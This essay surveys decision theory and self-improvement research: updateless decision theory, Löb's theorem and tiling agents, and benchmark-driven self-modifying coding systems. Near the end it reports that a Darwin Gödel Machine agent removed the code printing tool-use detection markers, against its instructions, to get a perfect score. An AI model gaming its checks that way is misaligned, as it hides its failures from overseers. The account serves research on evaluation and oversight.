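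One reader defended paying by imagining that Omega instead says it would have given you the prize, but found that you would have refused to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Since the two cases are equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when asked. Another reader replied that the cases are no longer equally likely once Omega has said how the coin landed. According to LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging, people generally agree that you should precommit if you can, and disagree only about what to do if you didn't. Parfit's view of Schelling's drug suggests one answer, that it is rational to become someone who pays but irrational to pay.

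In a more everyday case from the same discussion, your neighbour Bob spends $100 of his own money while you are out to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery. One of the two will win $10,000. He picks the wrong one and asks for his $100 back. Several readers thought you should pay him. But you have to go on living next to Bob, and you may want to encourage people to do you such favours. Bob might also have given the winnings to someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Our intuitions about Bob therefore only weakly support paying Omega.

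The LessWrong entry also describes a symmetric version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. With the sums used here, Omega asks for $10 however the coin lands, and gives you $100 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay end up $90 richer on either result, and people who always refuse get nothing. Caring about what you would have done on the other result therefore makes you richer in the actual world. But an agent that updates on the result of the toss could also pay, if it treats paying on heads as evidence that it would have paid on tails. The case supports treating the two responses as linked more than it supports ignoring the result of the toss.

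Schwarz raises a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, you can see that the million is there, but under FDT you disregard this and consider what would be in the box if FDT recommended something else.

The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such advice is easier to accept as cooperation with your past self than as a theory of rational choice. Paying Omega then resembles keeping a promise you would have made. Someone who accepts Hedden's time-slice view can still ask why they owe their past self anything. The question is less pressing for a designer, who writes the agent's code before the coin lands and can expect to gain $45 by making the agent pay.

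### Trusting an early prior

The designer's calculation assumes that the agent's original beliefs, its prior, are sensible. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a being called No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose No-mega's reward is $100, and let p be the prior probability that you will meet No-mega and not Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − p) and one of refusing is worth 100p, so you should pay only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. If a UDT agent starts with p at 40 per cent, it will refuse to pay whatever it later learns, even if Omega is standing in front of it and it is certain that No-mega will never appear.

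Defenders answered that there is no good reason to give No-mega so much weight. That is true, but an agent that updated would recover from this mistake, while the UDT agent has to choose the right weight at the start.

An agent with limited computing power is especially likely to get it wrong, because it forms its first beliefs before it has had time to think. Logical induction is a mathematical model of a reasoner that gradually works out what its beliefs imply. Its early beliefs can be almost anything, and Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible". They would like the agent to treat its later thinking as UDT treats the practice tosses, using it whenever that helps.

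They explain how this works for ordinary observations by splitting the expected utility of a choice φ into branches, one for each observation o:

E(u | φ) = Σ P(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o)

If a response to one observation has almost no effect on the utility of the other branches or on the probability of any branch, UDT recommends the same response as updating would. It departs from updating only when the prior implies there is something to gain elsewhere. In the No-mega case, the prior is wrong about this. Demski and colleagues have not yet extended the result to an agent's own thinking, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation there.

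A prior can also leave out a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can either swerve or dare the other to swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but has foreseen how she will respond. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they both dare. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would answer a dare with a dare, while a crazy one always dares.

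If Alice assigns the crazy predictor a prior probability of c, a policy of daring is worth −10c and a policy of swerving in response to a dare is worth −1, so she should adopt the policy of daring if c is below 10 per cent. If c is 5 per cent and the predictor dares, Alice can infer that it is the crazy one, since a normal predictor would have swerved, but under UDT she still dares and crashes.

Now suppose Alice had never thought of crazy predictors until this one dared. A closed-minded UDT agent would ignore the new idea and crash. An open-minded one would ask what prior probability it should have given the idea, then follow the policy that would have been best under that revised prior. It would not count the dare as evidence. If the revised probability is above 1/10, an open-minded Alice swerves.

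A normal predictor can exploit open-mindedness. If the predictor foresees that a dare will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, it will dare, and she will get −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They would rather accept the exploitation than give up that policy.

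A revised prior may still have the wrong weights. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes an AI that will learn within seconds whether people value rainbows or puppies. It gives each possibility a prior probability of one half. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making whichever one people turn out to value has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, and always making rainbows has an expected value of 50, so a UDT agent acts on the evidence.

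But people may also care about what the AI would have done if their values had been different. If they care about this just as much, always making rainbows is worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, while following the evidence is still worth 95. The UDT agent will then make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Demski proposes that the agent act as if its hypotheses were bargaining with one another. Each is entitled to at least what it would get from an agent that updates, and the agent chooses the policy with the largest product of gains above that level. This rules out always making rainbows, which would give the puppy hypothesis 0 instead of 90. In the comments, one reader thought that making rainbows was right, since they take fewer resources to make and both hypotheses are indifferent to which world they are in. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even split described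 what people want, but not if people have one true set of values and are unsure what it is. The proposal also has a technical weakness when two hypotheses want exactly opposite things. No policy can benefit both, so the product never exceeds zero and the agent has no reason to make improvements that would help all the others.

### What would follow if the algorithm answered differently?

If an agent's algorithm will refuse to pay Omega, the statement that it pays is false in the same way as 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, but to evaluate paying, the agent needs to know what in particular would follow if it paid. Philosophers call a supposition that is necessarily false, like this one, a counterpossible.

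Dai left the task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and said that how to handle mathematical uncertainty was an open problem. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) states both versions of UDT precisely, but the probabilities come from a function M whose workings are not part of the theory. Schwarz objects that FDT has the same gap, which its proponents acknowledge.

The formulas for UDT 1.0 and 1.1 use ordinary conditional probabilities, which are well defined as long as the agent doesn't know what it will do. But they can mislead an agent that is nearly certain what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will almost certainly take a bad action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. If it takes the best action, its hardware is probably damaged and it would pay a lot to be reset, so the best action may look worse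 than the bad one.

The lack of a theory of logical counterfactuals matters little when the other party runs an exact copy of the agent's code, since the two answers match on any reasonable account. It matters more when Omega is a person who has studied similar programs and guesses. Let r be the amount by which paying, instead of refusing, would raise the probability that Omega predicts payment. Paying gains ½ × r × $100 on average and costs ½ × $10, so it is worthwhile if r exceeds 10 per cent. This threshold is low, but without such a theory the agent has no agreed way to work out r. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein try one approach based on graphical models and another based on searching for proofs. They think a satisfactory theory has yet to be found.

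### Races to commit

In Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel will win if the other driver sees it. Agents that can predict each other therefore have a reason to commit early, before they have thought carefully. Macé and colleagues worry that such a commitment race could push an early AI system into a policy it would later regret.

UDT agents can fall into this trap without making any explicit commitment. Suppose two of them play Chicken with Alice's payoffs, and each thinks at the start that the other is 95 per cent likely to give way to a driver who is certain to dare. Daring unconditionally then has an expected payoff of −0.5, better than the −1 for giving way, so both dare and get −10. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that every agent faces a trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about the other player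 can avoid a crash, but the other player can exploit this.

In the discussion of Soto's post, Yudkowsky objected that a UDT agent never needs to avoid information. On this view, the agent responds to news as its past self would have wanted, so learning can't harm it. Soto agreed, but said the difficulty is deciding how much an action should depend on the news. The agent has to decide this using its prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. Yudkowsky's reply shows that UDT agents don't need to avoid learning, but they could still crash, because each driver could watch the other approach and still dare.

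Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. A more capable player finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Agents that get better at finding ways to cooperate may also get better at taking a little more than their share.

One commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent updates on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. Thinking longer would then never leave the agent worse off by its own standards, so it would have no reason to commit before it had thought. It would still pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss. But if Omega used a distant digit of π, the agent would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit. The commenter was willing to accept this loss, and noted that an agent that expected many such games could prepare for them by building another agent. Soto replied that the agent would have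 to choose any such precommitment before it had thought much about anything, so it might choose a bad one.

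## Proving that a successor is safe

An agent that knows which decision rule its successor should follow still needs grounds for believing that the successor will follow it. The strongest grounds would be a mathematical proof. An agent that plans to rewrite itself a million times has reason to want grounds that strong, because if each rewrite carried a one-in-a-million risk of irreparable harm, the chance of such harm occurring at least once would be 63 per cent.

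### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine may change any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. Schmidhuber explains in *Gödel Machines* (2003) that it starts with two components. One interacts with the outside world, perhaps using an ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its utility function, the resources that computing uses, and whatever its designers know about the environment.

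The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine and a proof about that program. The machine runs the program only if the proof ends in a statement of this form:

u(switch now) > u(don't switch)

Here u is the utility the machine can expect from that moment on. If the machine doesn't switch, the search continues, so the right-hand side already includes the value of every rewrite the searcher might find later. Proving the statement therefore proves that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but the optimality is relative to the axioms, utility function and proof searcher that the machine started with. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent. If they weren't, the machine could prove that any rewrite was worth making, and could run the first one it came up with.

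The machine doesn't always have to calculate the two utilities. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the change. But the machine has to ignore some good rewrites because they have no proof. He thinks this should not worry us, since humans can't do much with improvements that nobody can prove either. His argument is hard to accept, because engineers adopt most of their improvements after testing them, without a proof.

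The search could also take far too long. It tries short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. Suppose the first useful proof needs a program of 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of 10. That program gets 10⁻²⁰ of the time, so even if it would finish in 1,000 steps, the search takes roughly 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that the search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but that factor includes the 10²⁰ slowdown in this example.

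### Approving actions that nobody can foresee

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* uses a simpler model to study what such an agent could prove about its successors. The agent has a theory T, which is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them. An example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The agent takes an action only if T proves it safe, meaning that the action will achieve the agent's goal. If the agent finds no proof, it does nothing, which counts as harmless in the model. One available action is to build another agent.

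A parent that could work out everything its successor will ever do, and check each action, would hardly need a successor. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not have predicted its moves against the world champion, or they would have been champions themselves. According to the forum entry *Vingean reflection*, they relied on a more abstract belief, that Deep Blue was trying to win and was searching effectively for ways to do so. Vingean reflection means reasoning in this way about an agent whose exact behaviour one can't predict. In the model, this becomes a rule that the parent may prove statements about all its successor's actions, such as "every action it takes will be safe", but may not rely on knowing which actions it will take.

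Suppose the successor also uses T and acts only on proofs of safety. Let □φ mean "T proves φ", and let b be any action the successor might take. The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. If the successor does b, then □Safe(b).
2. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
3. Therefore, if the successor does b, then Safe(b).

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code, and it needs line 3 to approve the successor. Line 2 is the claim that T's proofs about safety are correct. Anyone who accepted T's axioms would grant this immediately, but the parent acts only on what T can prove, and T can't prove line 2 in general.

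### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "□φ → φ", then T proves φ. A theory can therefore show that any proof of a statement would be correct only when it already proves that statement. So the parent can trust a proof that b is safe (line 2) only if T already proves that b is safe. If T proved line 2 for every action, it would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones.

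The theorem applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and meets three conditions:

- A: If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- B: T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ.
- C: T proves that □φ implies □□φ.

The proof uses a sentence L which, in effect, reads "If T proves this sentence, then φ." Gödel showed how to construct such self-referring sentences in arithmetic. T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ. Now suppose that T also proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

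1. L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by A and B.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by B.
4. □L → □□L, by C.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the supposition that □φ → φ.
7. L, because line 6 is what L amounts to.
8. □L, from line 7 by A.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The argument works for any sentence φ. If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

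Writers on tiling call the parent's problem the Löbian obstacle. It can also arise for agents that don't reason in arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the usual logics of knowledge and belief in philosophy, computer science and game theory also meet conditions A to C. Several of them become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, the way L is a sentence about T's proofs. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this.

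The Gödel machine may have a similar difficulty. To prove that a faster proof searcher is worth installing, it has to compare two futures in which its later rewrites depend on what its axioms prove. If it can't rule out that its axioms will lead it to accept a harmful rewrite, finding proofs sooner might only make the harm happen sooner. Justifying the speed-up, which looked easy, would then require the machine to have the same trust in its own proofs.

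### A program that must accept chocolate

A forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, reduces the problem to a game. A program X is either offered chocolate or shown the source code of another program Y, which it can accept or reject as its successor. X is a winner if it takes chocolate when offered, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can consult an oracle that reports whether a given statement is provable in PA.

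Suppose X always says yes to chocolate. Whether it wins then depends on its test for accepting Y:

| X accepts Y if | Result |
|---|---|
| (never) | X wins but has no successors |
| Y has the same source code as X | X wins but rejects even a trivial edit of itself |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | X wins but rejects itself |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" | X accepts every program, so it loses |
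| PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | X wins and accepts itself |

A program X that requires a proof in PA that Y is a winner before accepting Y runs into the obstacle. Suppose another program obviously refuses chocolate, so that PA can prove it is a loser. To prove that X is a winner, PA would have to prove that X will never accept this other program, and therefore that PA will never prove the other program to be a winner. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which it can't do.

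To avoid this, X could require only a proof that "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". It would then accept itself, but it would also accept every other program, even one that refuses chocolate. Call the quoted statement S. By definition, a winner accepts only winners, so if X accepts Y, then S is true. X accepts Y exactly when PA proves S. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, so X accepts Y whatever program Y is.

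The last test in the table works by counting the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X never loses in one step. If PA's proofs are correct, nothing X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Then nothing X accepts can lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on for every number of steps. X accepts itself because no program can lose sooner than itself. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

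This argument still assumes that PA's proofs are correct, but the programmer makes that assumption and X doesn't have to. X proves only that its successor is no worse than X itself. The test also relies on the goal being to avoid something, because any failure then happens after a definite number of steps. It would be harder to apply the same idea to a goal such as eventually getting some chocolate.

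### Successors with weaker theories

A theory can prove that a weaker one is correct. Let PA+1 be PA with extra axioms that whatever PA proves is true, let PA+2 add the same axioms about PA+1, and so on. A parent that uses PA+3 can approve a successor that uses PA+2, which can approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses PA. The last agent has no weaker theory in the series to give a successor, so it can't approve one by this method.

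Starting with a stronger theory allows more generations of successors, but still only a finite number. A parent could use PA+ω, which lets it trust PA+n for every whole number n. But it has to give its successor some particular n, and then at most n generations can follow. Whatever number the parent picks, a larger one would have been better. Starting from larger infinite ordinals doesn't solve the problem, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

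Each generation also loses some mathematical ability. In one example, a player cuts heads off a hydra that grows new ones according to a fixed rule, and the player eventually wins whichever heads they cut. PA can prove this for any particular height of hydra, but it can't prove it for all heights at once. PA+1 can, because it can prove that PA has a proof for each height, and it assumes that PA's proofs are correct. An agent using PA+1 that gave its successor only PA would therefore build something that could prove less than it could, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

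### Two constructions and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two ways for an agent to approve successors without this decline. The first uses an infinite series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which trusts the next. If every theory trusted the next one unconditionally, T₀ could turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising every subscript by one. It would then trust its own proofs as well, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

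To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add a condition. Tₙ trusts the next theory only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory that is much stronger than PA. An agent can check this for its own number by calculation. But proving it for all numbers would prove ZF consistent, which the agent can't do, so it can't carry out the renumbering argument. The drawback is that reasoning in T₀ about what would follow if the condition always held leads to a proof that it fails for some number, and so that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

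The second construction, parametric polymorphism, adds to the theory a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. Under a new axiom, if κ is above zero and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. Suppose a successor proves that an action will cause no harm for κ steps. As long as κ is above zero, the parent can conclude that the action will cause no harm for κ − 1 steps.

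We can see from outside that the axiom is harmless whatever κ is. If κ is 0, the axiom makes no claim, and if it is true when κ is n, it is also true when κ is n + 1. The designers can therefore let κ be as large as they like and conclude that the agents are safe for that many steps. But it isn't clear what κ would mean to an agent that had to act on beliefs about it. The two constructions show that agents can approve an unlimited line of successors whose theories never fall below a fixed strength, but neither was meant as a realistic design.

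*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver, calls these constructions clever but nonstandard. Weaver instead gives the agent a concept of assertibility, without assuming that every statement either is or isn't assertible. The resulting system can verify its own soundness in terms of assertibility. Weaver also considers a more cautious arrangement where the second agent may prove theorems but not act, so the first agent only has to decide whether to believe the theorems. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

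### The button that nobody presses

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares discuss a case called the procrastination paradox, and they later wrote a report on Vingean reflection, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work took place.)

Suppose a new agent is in charge each day, and the agents' only goal is for one of them to press a button, no matter which day. If an agent's theory proves that a later agent will press the button, the agent does something else. Otherwise it presses the button. Suppose also that each agent's theory implies that whatever the next agent's theory proves is true.

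Monday's agent reasons that Tuesday's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Monday's agent trusts such a proof, so it concludes that somebody will press the button after Monday in either case, and it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way about its successor, so nobody ever presses the button.

Each agent reasoned correctly, but its trust was misplaced because it relied on a proof whose conclusion was false. This is a serious problem for the construction based on ZF. Each agent can check that its own number encodes no contradiction, so it trusts the next agent and leaves the button unpressed. The theories are consistent only because each also proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. An agent with that number would have no reason to trust its successor, so it would press the button. If ZF is consistent, there is no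 such number, and no agent ever presses the button.

A series of agents with ever weaker theories avoids this problem. Once the series reaches PA, the agent can't trust its successor, so it presses the button. Agents that use κ also get the button pressed eventually. Their theory proves nothing false about the button, because everything it proves must hold even when κ is 0 and the agent trusts nothing.

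### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Critics have pointed out that programmers already prove useful things about complicated software without being hindered by Löb's theorem. There is no general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe, but an agent that writes its own successor can choose a design that is easy to check. For instance, it might divide the situations the successor could face into a finite number of groups and check every possible move from one group to another. The agent could also require a safety proof for every rewrite.

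Defenders of the research reply that the problem arises from the rule of accepting only proven rewrites. We think the rule is safe because we believe that whatever the agent proves safe will be safe. The agent would need the same belief to approve a successor that follows the same rule. Checking the code in detail might be enough for the next version, but nobody can check the millionth version in advance, because a much more capable agent will have designed it. The natural argument is that the millionth version will be safe because the version before it builds only what it has proved safe, and this argument depends on trusting proofs one hasn't seen.

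The critics also note that people predict themselves and one another reasonably well without running into the obstacle. Defenders agree, but think that ordinary reasoning is too error-prone for an agent that will rewrite itself many times. An agent that rewrites itself a billion times would have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding disaster only if the risk per rewrite were no more than about one in 100 billion.

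The defenders are right that ordinary reasoning is nowhere near that reliable, but a proof doesn't guarantee that reliability either, because its axioms may be wrong. If they misdescribe the hardware, or if the definition of "safe" leaves something out, every rewrite can have the same flaw even though every proof is valid. Formal proof removes errors in deduction, which may not be the largest source of error.

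A designer could also avoid the obstacle by keeping the proof checker outside the agent's control. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that systems able to modify themselves should have to supply proofs with their modifications, which has become more practical with progress in verification and large language models. The designer trusts the checker, and the agent only has to satisfy it, just as the successful chocolate program satisfies its test without proving itself a winner. But the agent can't adopt better axioms or a better standard of proof, even when it would be right to.

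Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle entirely. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes a similar suggestion about agents that rely on plausible arguments short of proof.

### Benchmarks instead of proofs

Today's systems that rewrite themselves mostly do without proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how each agent's language model was trained. The paper's system tries out each change instead.

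The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. At each step, an outer program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The language model itself never changes, and the agents can't edit the outer program.

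SWE-bench is a set of real problems in open-source software. After 80 steps, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks used, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and a way to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

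Two comparisons suggest that self-modification contributed to these gains. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line.

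The improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the first agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent. The improvements carried over less well from Polyglot to SWE-bench, where the agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent, against 20 per cent for the first agent.

A test score is much less reliable than a proof, partly because of luck. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. With 50 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by 7 percentage points, and picking the highest of many scores tends to favour a lucky one.

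A score can also measure the wrong thing. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from pretending to use tools. The language model sometimes wrote out the result of a test it had never run. The evaluation detected this by checking for markers in the agent's logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. It still had the original problem, but the evaluation could no longer detect it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that such cheating was more common when the code was visible.

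A Gödel machine could make the same mistake if its axioms defined utility as the score. It would correctly prove that removing the markers raised its utility.

Several later systems change how successors are chosen. An agent's own score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will perform, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The result is plausible because Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also evaluates a rewrite by everything that follows from it. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate the measure from the descendants it has already tested.

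*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also edit the procedure that generates their improvements, which the original kept fixed. This removes the assumption that getting better at coding also makes an agent better at improving itself. It also gives agents more ways to do damage, since a bad edit can now affect how they generate all later edits.

Scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one system at 56.7 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks and another at 78.3 per cent. The systems use different language models, so the difference doesn't show how much better one method of self-modification is than another. The paper also describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from it. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the agent that reviews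 the work evolves along with the agent that does it.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, bring back some of the rigour of the original design. Their system accepts a rewrite only if a statistical test supports it, and it limits the total chance of ever accepting one that is no improvement. For example, a designer who will tolerate a 5 per cent chance might allow 2.5 per cent for the first test, 1.25 per cent for the second, and halve the allowance for each test after that. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, however many tests there are. But the tenth test is allowed an error rate of only about 0.005 per cent, so a rewrite needs much stronger evidence to pass, and the system will reject more rewrites that would have helped. The guarantee applies to whatever objective the designer specifies. It protects against lucky scores, but the agent that removed its markers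 would have passed, because the increase in its score was genuine.

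## Trust in successors without proof

People who trust a colleague rarely have proof that the colleague will act well. They expect it, and they expect that interfering would make things worse. An agent that maximises expected utility can treat its successor the same way, leaving it alone unless the agent expects to gain by changing it. The agent then needs reasonable estimates, but not a proof that every action will be safe.

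### Why Löb's theorem doesn't carry over

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013, as Demski and colleagues recount, that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. For such agents, "T proves φ" becomes "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 1 − a", where a is a small tolerance. Löb's proof relies on condition C, under which a theory that proves something also proves that it has proved it, but an agent can't know its own probabilities that exactly. If it did, it would be certain whether the sentence "The agent gives this sentence a probability below 30 per cent" was true. It would have to give the sentence a probability of 1, which would make it false, or 0, which would make it true. The agent can avoid this contradiction if it knows its probabilities only to within some margin, which can be as small as we like but not zero.

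That margin blocks the proof. Suppose the self-referring sentence L reads "If the agent assigns this sentence a probability of at least 90 per cent, then φ." The argument now shows only that φ follows if the agent assigns L slightly more than 90 per cent. L asserts that φ follows even at exactly 90 per cent, so the agent can't conclude L, and the last three lines of Löb's proof don't follow.

The probabilistic version of the theorem is false, because it fails when φ is "0 = 1". The agent can disprove 0 = 1, so it can also prove that it gives "0 = 1" a probability of at most 1 per cent. "The agent gives 0 = 1 at least 90 per cent" is then provably false, and a false statement implies anything. The agent can therefore prove "If the agent gives 0 = 1 at least 90 per cent, then 0 = 1." This proof is harmless, although a consistent theory can never prove the matching statement about its own proofs.

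This removes an obstacle, but to trust a successor, the agent must still expect the successor's choices to turn out well, and the argument gives it no reason to. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a forum post about a theory of this kind, warned that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. Resolving it would require a version of the theory that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

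Using probabilities doesn't remove every problem that self-reference causes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gate, a program that must accept proposed rewrites that are improvements and reject all others. No program can do this in general, because someone can write a proposal that behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Randomising the gate doesn't help if its chance of error must stay below a fixed bound. A gate with a finite list of proposals and a limited test can check everything, but a series of rewrites that each raise the test score may lower the true score.

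Results about trust avoid this problem because they show only that an agent has no wish to change its successor, not that it would recognise every improvement.

### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues define one agent-moment as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. An editor who could only delete a draft might leave it alone, but she might change it if she could correct a sentence. By the same definition, people trust an AI system if they wouldn't wish it to act differently, and an AI system trusts people if it is content to let them act, even when they are about to shut it down.

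An agent can trust a successor that doesn't deserve it. Two agents with the same mistaken beliefs will usually approve of each other.

The proofs compare each self-modification with a way of getting the same behaviour without one. A self-modifying action fixes some of the policy's responses to other observations, which include the agent's memory. Each such action has a lookalike that appears the same without modifying the agent. For a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, the lookalike is pretending to rewire itself, convincingly enough that no observer could tell.

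We can convert a self-modifying policy π into an effective policy, eff(π), which behaves outwardly just like π but never modifies itself. Wherever π would rewire the agent, we have the agent only pretend to do so, and we write into the policy the responses that the rewiring would have forced. If any of these responses are also self-modifications, we repeat the procedure. For this to work, modifications must never fail, every chain of them must end, and the order in which we remove them must not matter.

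### A theorem about choosing everything at once

Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses its whole policy in one step. It assumes Policy Fairness:

If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π\* = π₁) = E(u | π\* = π₂)

Here π\* is the agent's own policy, and E(u | …) is its expected utility under its prior beliefs. This assumption formalizes the requirement that a decision problem be fair. An assumption like this is necessary because an environment could otherwise penalize every agent that did not modify itself.

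The theorem is that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Let πₘ be such a policy. Its effective policy, eff(πₘ), contains no self-modifications, so eff(eff(πₘ)) = eff(πₘ). By Policy Fairness, πₘ and eff(πₘ) therefore have the same expected utility. The agent could have chosen eff(πₘ), so πₘ can't be better than every policy without self-modifications.

Policy Fairness also rules out some environments that aren't spiteful. If thinking drains a robot's battery, the robot can save power by choosing its afternoon route in advance, even if it would have chosen the same route later. Its utility then depends on how it decides, so the theorem doesn't apply. Many ordinary reasons for changing a program, such as making it faster, fall outside the theorem for the same reason.

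Even where the theorem applies, it shows almost nothing about trust in successors. UDT 1.1 chooses a policy once, so it has no later choices to trust. An agent that repeated the calculation at every observation would still never have to reason about a successor whose choices it didn't know, which is the problem Vingean reflection addresses.

Demski's later essay *coherent care* builds fairness into the definition of a decision problem, which it treats as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. The function can run the procedure on any situation and use the resulting choice, as Omega does in counterfactual mugging, but it can't read the procedure's source code. The essay also requires the beliefs a problem gives the procedure to match what happens when the procedure makes the choices. The trust theorems have no such requirement and use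 whatever expectations the agent has. An agent with badly wrong beliefs could therefore meet all their conditions and leave alone a successor that was about to do terribly.

### Theorems about choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to its present observation and is uncertain about its other responses, so it can trust or distrust them. Theorem 2 states that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given Policy Fairness and the further assumption of Policy Coordination. Policy Coordination requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses, taken singly, also looks at least as good as the agent's own response.

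To prove this, suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Its effective policy is just as good as its actual policy, by fairness. The lookalike action, which belongs to the effective policy, must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one, by coordination. This contradicts the strict preference.

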